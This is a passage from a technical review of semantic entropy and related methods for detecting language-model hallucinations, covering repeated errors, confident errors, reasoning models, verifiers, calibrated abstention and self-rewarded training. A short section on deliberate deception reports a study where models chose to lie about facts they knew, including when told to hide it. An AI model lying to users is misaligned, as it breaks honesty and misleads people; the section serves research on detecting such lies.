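Measured values can still be slightly above 0.5, because a study may use one batch of samples to identify the repeated errors and a new batch to compute the score. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. There is a 46% chance that 15 samples all agree, so the error may well count as self-consistent. But there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten new samples differs and raises the score above 0.

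With the 2023 formula for estimating semantic entropy, the score can be above 0 even when all the samples fall in one cluster, because that cluster's estimated probability can be below 1. Two questions on which all the samples agree can therefore get different scores, and the difference may help slightly in telling which answer is wrong.

### How common repeated errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on repeated and varying errors. They used questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Each model first gave a greedy answer, which Llama 3.1 70B graded against the reference. If the answer was wrong, the model gave 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. The error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed one another, and as inconsistent otherwise.

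For each model, the researchers built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, keeping the numbers of right and wrong answers equal across the two sets. These are the average AUROCs over four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
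| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, the same as its averages. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, its score on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

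Semantic entropy's score collapses on repeated errors almost by definition, because the researchers sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed. The same sorting helps to explain its high score on inconsistent errors. The drops for the other methods are more informative. The probes lost 0.10 to 0.14 on average, even though they do not use the samples. The internal state behind a repeated error seems to resemble the state behind a right answer more closely than the state behind an inconsistent error does, much as Cheang and colleagues found for errors based on a learned association.

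Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of the total. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of error:

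$$\text{AUROC}=(1-c)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}+c\,A_{\text{self-consistent}}$$

Here *c* is the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent. Suppose a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 100 of each. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would score 0.80 on the small model and 0.67 on the large one, so it would be worse at detecting the large model's errors even though there are fewer of them.

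The number of self-consistent errors depends partly on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes answers more uniform than the temperature of 1 in the *Nature* experiments. If two answers differ in a single token and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the probability of the less likely one drops to 0.012 at 0.5. The chance that 15 samples all give the likelier answer then rises from 21% to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would probably vary at temperature 1. Mistakes by the entailment judge lower the count, because 16 answers form 120 pairs and a single wrong verdict is enough to make a self-consistent error count as inconsistent.

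In other studies, the share varies widely with the task. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The share whose samples all had the same meaning must be at least that large, since differently worded answers can mean the same thing. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers whose samples formed a single cluster ranged across seven datasets from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. A lenient judge could also produce a figure like 99% by merging long summaries that differ in one number.

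Token probabilities can recover some of the lost information. Among the questions with a single cluster, an uncertainty measure based on the most probable tokens was typically higher for hallucinated answers on six of the seven datasets. But that measure also fails when the model assigns a high probability to every token in a wrong answer.

### Falsehoods learned in training

Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training as possible reasons why models repeat errors, but they do not establish the cause. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions. The average score was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the models were nearly as consistent when wrong as when right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77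 to 0.92 for probes.

This conflicts with the results of Aichberger and colleagues, who measured AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.90 on TruthfulQA with a corrected estimator and older OPT models. The difference could come from the number of samples, the grading or the models. The OPT models may have learned the popular misconceptions less well and so repeated them less consistently.

### Confident errors about known facts

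A model can also repeat a wrong answer to a question that it is able to answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps:

1. **Check for knowledge.** The model answers a question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference.
2. **Change the prompt.** The researchers put new text in front of the question. One version is a child's request for help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only a passing grade, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
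3. **Measure certainty.** If the greedy answer is now wrong, the researchers compute three scores: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy.

An error counted as certain if its score was on the confident side of a threshold. The threshold was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain by this standard, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

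The Alice and Bob prompt is strange, so ordinary users might not see such errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the test with 56 prompts that were more natural and that human raters judged to be neutral. They also tried prompts that asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

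Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they knew. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of those errors were confident. Measured by semantic entropy alone, the share for Mistral 7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Google search questions, and for the version of Mistral tuned to follow instructions it was 23% and 31%. Confident errors are still uncommon as a share of all answers. Mistral's figures for TriviaQA imply roughly one per 200 known questions.

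*HACK* checked that the models had the knowledge by using steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it toward true answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

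The percentages for semantic entropy are less certain than the existence of these errors. Both papers use the 2023 formula, which can make a wrong answer look uncertain even when nine of ten answers agree on it. The corrected formula could give different percentages.

These errors are often specific to a prompt. *HACK* compared two types of prompt and found that only 29% to 47% of the errors produced by either type occurred with both. Rewording a prompt might therefore reveal a confident error that sampling the same prompt again would not. Rewording would not always work, because confident errors recurred across prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did.

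Semantic entropy can still detect some errors about facts the model knows. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the point at which a model starts to state its answer. In nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs. It often lost because its probability was divided among several spellings. For example, "Saint" might have a probability of 0.25 and "St" 0.20, both leading to the right name, while a wrong name has 0.35. Greedy decoding then picks the wrong name, although the right one has a higher total probability of 0.45.

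Semantic entropy is well suited to detecting errors when the model also gives the right answer some of the time. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2, it will appear at least once in 89% of batches of ten samples at temperature 1, and clustering will group the different ways of writing it. A confident error, which the model repeats in every sample, is therefore harder to catch, and studies of what models know need to distinguish between these two kinds of error.

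### Errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning on or off without any change to their weights. Comparing each model with itself avoids confusing the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training.

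Each model answered every problem eight times. The study measures concentration with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the problem and *n*<sub>a</sub> is the number of those equal to *a*. If six answers are wrong, and four are 12 and two are 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. If all six are the same, the index is 1.

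Reasoning raised the index in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on multiple-choice science questions. The number of distinct answers on the mathematics problems fell from 522 to 339.

A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning, so the problems it still gets wrong may differ from those it gets wrong without it. To control for this, Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine combinations that had enough problems to compare.

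This makes errors harder to detect from disagreement, but reasoning also reduces the number of errors. On average, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement among the samples remained a good sign of a right answer. For the smaller model, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it on the main mathematics benchmark, and 0.87 and 0.81 on the other four benchmarks. Entropy over the eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across the models tested. This measure is nearly the same as discrete semantic entropy when answers are numbers or letters.

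The experiment shows only the effect of switching reasoning on, not the effect of training a model to reason. Althoubi cites other research in which reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced the variety of reasoning steps a model explores, and training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself could strengthen the tendency. The collision index measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, not how often all eight samples share one error. An average of 0.51 means that such pairs match about half the time, which still leaves disagreement for semantic entropy to measure.

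A model's samples can also agree on a multiple-choice answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Althoubi describes earlier work in which the accuracy of a model's majority answers fell from 50% to 29% when researchers shuffled the options. The model had evidently favored certain positions in the list, and every sample shared that preference.

### Mistakes that later text builds on

In a long answer, an early mistake can make later ones more consistent, as when a model gives someone the wrong profession and then invents a career to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, calls the test of this effect "detector blindness". Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with web search, labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. The study then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims directly after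 it:

| Model | First unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The score was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which numbered 10,900, compared with 2,858 earlier ones. Next-token entropy similarly rose sharply at the start of a fabrication but lost half of that rise within one token, because fluent text soon becomes predictable again whether or not it is true.

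Fabrications also tended to follow one another. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% after an unsupported one. The ratio of the second rate to the first grew with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for this one.

"Blindness" overstates the result, because the score fell by about a third, not to zero. The comparison also includes only unsupported claims. The study gives no AUROC for distinguishing the later ones from true claims, so it doesn't show whether a detector would miss them. Chakrabarti says the experiment tests a mechanism and does not rank detectors. A language model assigned the labels and no human checked them, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop because it appeared in all four models.

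A further experiment supports the idea that early mistakes cause later ones. The method ran a larger model alongside the first and compared the probabilities the two gave to next tokens. Where these diverged too far, it reduced the probability of tokens on which the disagreement was unusual. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method needs a stronger model at every step, so it is more useful as a test of the cause than as a practical remedy. For detection, it is simpler to question each claim in a separate session without the earlier text, as Fan and colleagues do.

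### Deliberate deception

Farquhar and colleagues exclude lies from the errors their method is meant to detect. If a model gives the same lie in every sample, the semantic entropy is 0, so a low score is not evidence of honesty. A model that gives a different lie each time would get a high score, but the score would reflect the inconsistency of its answers rather than the intention to deceive.

There appears to be no direct test of semantic entropy on deliberate lies, so this conclusion rests on the formula. Researchers have instead looked for lies in models' internal states. *Rift* (2026) put two models in situations where they could choose to lie about facts they knew. Qwen 7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3 on 11 of 35, and the models made up the false answers themselves. A measure called residual rank, computed from the model's hidden states, was higher for every lie than for a truthful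 answer about the same fact. Telling the model to hide its deception did not make the lies harder to detect.

These results are encouraging but come from only 35 lies, in situations the researchers designed. Each comparison also used a truthful answer to the same question as a baseline, which a real detector would not have. *Rift* warns that residual rank can rise with prompt length, which makes different situations harder to compare.

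### Using a second model as a check

One reply to this problem is that a mistake one model always makes may be rare in another. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This result covers only one pair of models, and the larger model probably makes fewer errors overall. But *HACK* found similarly little overlap among three models of about the same size. On questions that both models in a pair could answer, only 9% to 16% of the errors made by either model were made by both.

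Tan and colleagues use this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe on the verifier's hidden state then estimates whether the answer is wrong, and the method combines this estimate with that of an ordinary accuracy probe on the first model:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight λ comes from a separate set of validation questions. If the first model's probe gives an error score of 0.2, the verifier's gives 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. The verifier needs only one pass through the text and doesn't have to generate an answer, but both probes need labeled training examples.

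On self-consistent errors, the second probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets. Inconsistent errors remained easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92.

The researchers also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B on the self-consistent errors from SciQ, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

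| Verifier | Weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small verifiers did slightly worse than the model's own probe but still improved the combination, so they must add different information. Llama 3.2 3B helped more than Qwen2.5 3B, which comes from the same family as the model it was checking. With the large verifiers, the method relied mostly or entirely on the verifier. Much of their benefit may therefore come from using a more capable model, and the study does not test whether asking that model the question directly would work as well.

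### Entropy over several models

Semantic entropy can be calculated from several models' answers without any training. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, applied it to computer programs. They ran the sampled programs on a set of test inputs and clustered those that produced identical outputs. One problem asks how many steps it takes to collect certain numbers by going backward through a list. Qwen3-8B wrote three differently worded programs with the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was 0. GLM4-9B made a different mistake by going through the list forward. Combining both models' programs exposed a disagreement, which showed that something was wrong even though neither model had found the right solution.

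Repeated wrong answers were common on easy programming problems. The researchers took six programs per problem and looked at problems for which at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behavior on 31% of those problems with GLM4-9B and 49% with Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the figure was 6%.

Their score, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the models' cluster probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. For *L* models with cluster distributions *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>L</sub> and an average distribution $\bar p$, it splits into two parts:

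$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}H(p_i)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first sum is the average semantic entropy of the individual models, and the second measures how much they disagree with one another. If one model always answers G12D and another always answers G12C, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.69.

Wei and colleagues measured how strongly uncertainty correlated with the share of hidden tests that the programs passed, where −1 would be ideal. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B had already reached −0.74 on its own programs. The combination of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence for the method because it reached −0.71, compared with −0.60 and −0.67 for the two models alone. Pairs from the same family gained less, and gpt-oss-120B gained almost nothing from the smaller model in its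 family.

The improvement was larger for deciding which programs to accept. With acceptance of faulty programs limited to 5%, single-model semantic entropy accepted 40% of the correct programs for Qwen3-8B, while the ensemble score accepted 72%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the share rose from 18% to 49%, even though its partner model came from the same family. Part of these gains may come from the programs rather than the score, because the ensemble also selects its final program from a mixed pool.

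*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to factual questions. Its collaborative entropy is the average semantic entropy of the models plus a weighted measure of how far each model's answers differ from the group average. When every model has the same weight, the formula is identical to ensemble semantic entropy.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, collaborative entropy had an AUROC of 0.683 with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.670 for the average of the two models' semantic entropies. That difference is too small to mean much with 200 questions. With Mistral 7B added, the AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.687 for the average. But using collaborative entropy to decide which questions to refuse improved accuracy no more than using ordinary semantic entropy. Its AURAC was slightly lower in both tests, at 0.174 against 0.176 with two models and 0.121 against 0.123 with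 three.

A second model can also cause false alarms. If one model always gives the right answer and the other always gives the same wrong one, the score is 0.69, the same as if each model repeated a different wrong answer. A weaker second model may therefore raise the score on many questions that the stronger model answers correctly.

Collaborative entropy can't detect errors that all the models share. Sun and colleagues prove that it is 0 exactly when every model puts all its probability on the same meaning, which they describe as "We are very sure." If two models have learned the same misconception from the same websites, both will repeat it and the score will be 0. The earlier derivation then applies to the whole group, and AUROC on those shared errors can't exceed 0.5 however many samples each model gives.

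## Using the score to refuse, retrieve or train

A system can respond to high semantic entropy by declining to answer or by searching for documents before it answers. Developers can also use the score to train a model to admit ignorance or to give more consistent answers.

### Refusing above a threshold

The simplest rule is to answer only if the score is at or below a threshold. A lower threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but it reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

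Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 invented questions right. It gets 41 of the 45 questions with a semantic entropy of 0 right, and 15 of the 20 with scores above 0 and up to 0.7. Above that, it gets 11 of 20 right for scores up to 1.4, and only 3 of 15 for higher scores. The last two columns give one point for a right answer and subtract one or three for a wrong one:

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Points, wrong = −1 | Points, wrong = −3 |
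|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 | −20 |
| Threshold of 1.4 | 85 | 67 | 18 | 79% | 49 | 13 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 65 | 56 | 9 | 86% | 47 | 29 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.4 to 0.7 removes nine wrong answers but also eleven right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses three points, but not if it loses one. Four wrong answers have a score of 0, so a threshold can remove them only if the system refuses every question.

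### Calibrating the threshold

The 86% applies only to these 100 questions. With 65 answers, its margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points. It will also tend to be too high if someone tried many thresholds and kept the best one, and it may not hold if users ask different kinds of questions.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that turn labeled examples into a guarantee about new ones. Their basic rule chooses the threshold that refuses the fewest questions while satisfying

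$$\frac{W+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here *n* is the number of calibration questions, *W* is the number the system would answer wrongly at that threshold, and α is the permitted error rate. In effect, the rule adds one more question and assumes the system gets it wrong. With a limit of 10%, the threshold of 0.7 passes in the example, because (9 + 1)/101 is 9.9%, but 1.4 fails at 18.8%. With a limit of 4%, the system would have to refuse everything, because the four wrong answers with a score of 0 already give 5%.

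The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α, averaged over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. This guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It therefore does not cover medical questions when the threshold was calibrated on trivia.

The limit is also a share of all questions, including refused ones. In the example, nine wrong answers to 100 questions satisfy the 10% limit, but they make up 14% of the 65 answers that users see. The proof works only for a quantity that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, such as the number of wrong answers. The share of given answers that are wrong may rise.

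Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the calibration rule on Google's Gemini Pro, using match counts instead of semantic entropy. A match count is how many of ten extra samples agree with the model's zero-temperature answer. The researchers note that entropy doesn't score individual answers, but the rule accepts any confidence score, so it would also work with semantic entropy.

One test used puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, with a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions. When the system used match counts as the score, it answered 6.5% of the test questions wrongly and refused 11%. When it used the answer's log-probability instead, it answered 8.4% wrongly and refused 22%. The two scores did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

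Small calibration sets can lead to many more refusals. With 15 calibration questions, the match-count system refused 58% of the puzzles on average, compared with 14% when it had 20. The formula explains much of the difference. One wrong answer among 15 gives 2/16, or 12.5%, which exceeds the limit, while one among 20 gives 2/21, or 9.5%, which is within it.

Calibration can also limit false alarms, which are warnings about questions that the model answers well. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, collect a calibration set of such questions and measure how unusual a new score would be among them:

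$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1+\text{number of calibration questions}}$$

If 29 of 1,000 calibration questions have scores at least as high, *p* is 30/1,001, or about 0.03. The method computes a *p*-value for semantic entropy and for three other measures of variation, sorts the four values from smallest to largest, and gives a warning if any is below the limit for its position. The limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048 before a small safety correction. Values of 0.030, 0.031, 0.035 and 0.20 would trigger a warning because the third is below 0.036, even though none is below 0.012. A limit of 0.10 for all four values would cause too many false alarms, because each measure adds its own chance of one.

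With enough calibration questions, this keeps the false alarm rate below the chosen level, but it does not guarantee how many bad answers the system catches. At a false alarm rate of 10%, semantic entropy alone caught 51% to 57% of the problem questions on CoQA and 76% to 87% on TriviaQA. The combination caught 57% to 71% on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA.

These figures don't test the guarantee. Li and colleagues adjusted the limits empirically to reach 10%, and acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee. They also counted a question as well answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples were right. That rule puts most questions with varied answers in the problem group, which favors any score that measures variation.

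### Searching only when the model is uncertain

Some systems search for documents while the model is writing. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) puts the delay at 100 to 500 milliseconds per search of an outside source, and in many systems the writing pauses until the search finishes. An uncertainty score can limit searches to the points where the model seems to need outside information.

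The system decides when to search using the entropy of the next token, not semantic entropy. A small network reads the model's internal state and predicts whether this entropy will soon cross a threshold. The warning signs appear about 8 to 16 tokens before it does. Another component may wait up to five tokens until a phrase is complete enough for a useful search. A small language model then writes the query, and the search runs while the main model continues writing.

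Across four question sets, the system made 31% fewer searches per 1,000 tokens and cut total response time by up to 43.5%. Its answer quality stayed within 1% of systems that stop writing to search. Uncertainty accounts for only part of these savings, because the system also searches while it writes and skips searches when recently retrieved documents already cover the topic.

Standard semantic entropy would be poorly suited to deciding when to search, because generating ten answers could take longer than the search it might avoid. A semantic entropy probe would be more practical, since it can estimate the score before the model starts answering. But neither would trigger a search when the model repeats the same misconception every time, even if a document could have corrected it.

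### Training a model to admit ignorance

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse without needing extra samples when it is in use. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten answers per question. The training target was "I don't know the answer" if the entropy was above a threshold, and the model's own low-temperature answer otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these targets, usually with 2,000 questions.

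They measured the results with the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), which penalizes both wrong answers and lost right answers:

$$\text{AED}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *I* the number of wrong answers and *C* the number of right ones. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gets every question wrong scores 1. In the example of 100 questions, answering everything gives 0.30, the threshold of 1.4 gives 0.27 and the threshold of 0.7 gives 0.32. The strictest rule therefore has the worst AED, although it cuts wrong answers from 30 to 9.

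The table compares two versions of the method, which used different entailment judges, with two rivals. R-Tuning trains the model to refuse questions it got wrong, and R-Tuning-U uses naive entropy:

| Answers and test questions | Original model | Semantic entropy, Llama judge | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa judge | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same question set | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
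| Sentences, other question sets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 |
| Short, same question set | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Short, other question sets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

The paper's advertised reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates" is a reduction in AED relative to the weakest rival (0.364 versus 0.521). Relative to the original model, the reduction is only 4%. With DeBERTa as the judge, training made sentence-length answers worse on AED.

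Creating the training targets doesn't require correct answers, but Tjandra and colleagues needed them to choose the entropy threshold, which they selected by its AED on validation questions. The method can also reinforce repeated errors, because a wrong answer that the model gives in all ten samples becomes a training target.

### Rewarding agreement without labels

Reinforcement learning can also reward low semantic entropy directly. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). Each sampled answer's reward is the share of samples in its meaning cluster. EMPO then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

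Suppose the model answers 1998 in six of ten samples, 1999 in three and 2001 in one. The rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which the adjustment changes to 0.78, −0.89 and −2.00. If the right year is 1999, this update pushes the model away from it. To reduce such damage, EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, where the most common answer is unreliable. It also skips those with very low entropy, where further training could make the model overconfident.

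EMPO used 20,000 mathematics questions, without their answers, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, while a similar method that rewarded correct answers reached 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for training with correct answers. But before EMPO training, the model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five solved examples, so much of that gain probably came from abilities it already had.

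Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The trained model was more likely to succeed within a few attempts, but the original model often matched or beat it when given tens or hundreds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a less radical option, SEED-GRPO, which keeps the rewards for correct answers and uses semantic entropy only to adjust the updates.

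### Whether varied errors become repeated ones

EMPO makes a model's answers more alike. If training makes a wrong answer that appeared in six of ten samples appear in all ten, the score falls to 0 and no longer flags the error.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this process for majority voting, which rewards only the most common answer. The paper proves that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. It classifies EMPO as a softer form of majority voting and extends the argument to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs.

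In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. For 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward was the average log-probability of the generated text, so this is only indirect evidence about EMPO.

Longer training can make the problem worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while its reward for agreement jumped. By the end, the model gave nearly the same final answer whatever the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar collapse in which the reasoning stayed largely structured but the final answer was consistent but wrong.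 Semantic entropy can't detect any errors if every question gets the same answer in every sample.

Wrong majority answers seem to cause this collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the majority answers became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and excluding the wrong ones from training kept performance stable. This filtering requires an answer key. So does Shafayat and colleagues' remedy of stopping training when accuracy on a small labeled set peaks.

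Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that wrong majority answers can do little harm in training. Each training step combines updates from many problems, so errors specific to single problems largely cancel out. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update was expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct-or-incorrect labels did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a common rule did. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail when many errors share a pattern, as with common misconceptions.

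Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a compatible explanation of the collapse. A bias that affects all problems, such as a preference for a particular number, receives a training signal from every problem, while each problem's own parameters receive only a small share. With more problems, the shared bias has more time to grow before the model settles on separate answers. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but not on 512 or more. In a small model, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction.

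Rewarding agreement therefore doesn't always turn varied errors into repeated ones, but the risk is higher when training is long or the errors share a pattern. These experiments measured accuracy and reward, but not how well semantic entropy detects errors after training. A direct test would measure its AUROC and the share of errors repeated across all samples, both before and after training.

### Evidence from practice

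None of these studies of refusal, retrieval or training reports a clinical trial or commercial product that uses semantic entropy, or names a leading AI company that has confirmed using it. The Gemini Pro experiments involved a commercial model, but they used match counts and benchmark questions.

Language models make enough errors in medicine for a reliable warning to be useful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Checking each claim with semantic entropy might catch some of the hallucinations, but it can't detect missing information.

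A warning also has to improve doctors' decisions. Artsi and colleagues cite a randomized trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy, although the model alone reached 90%. A hospital trial of semantic entropy would therefore need to measure whether doctors act on the warnings and whether their decisions improve.
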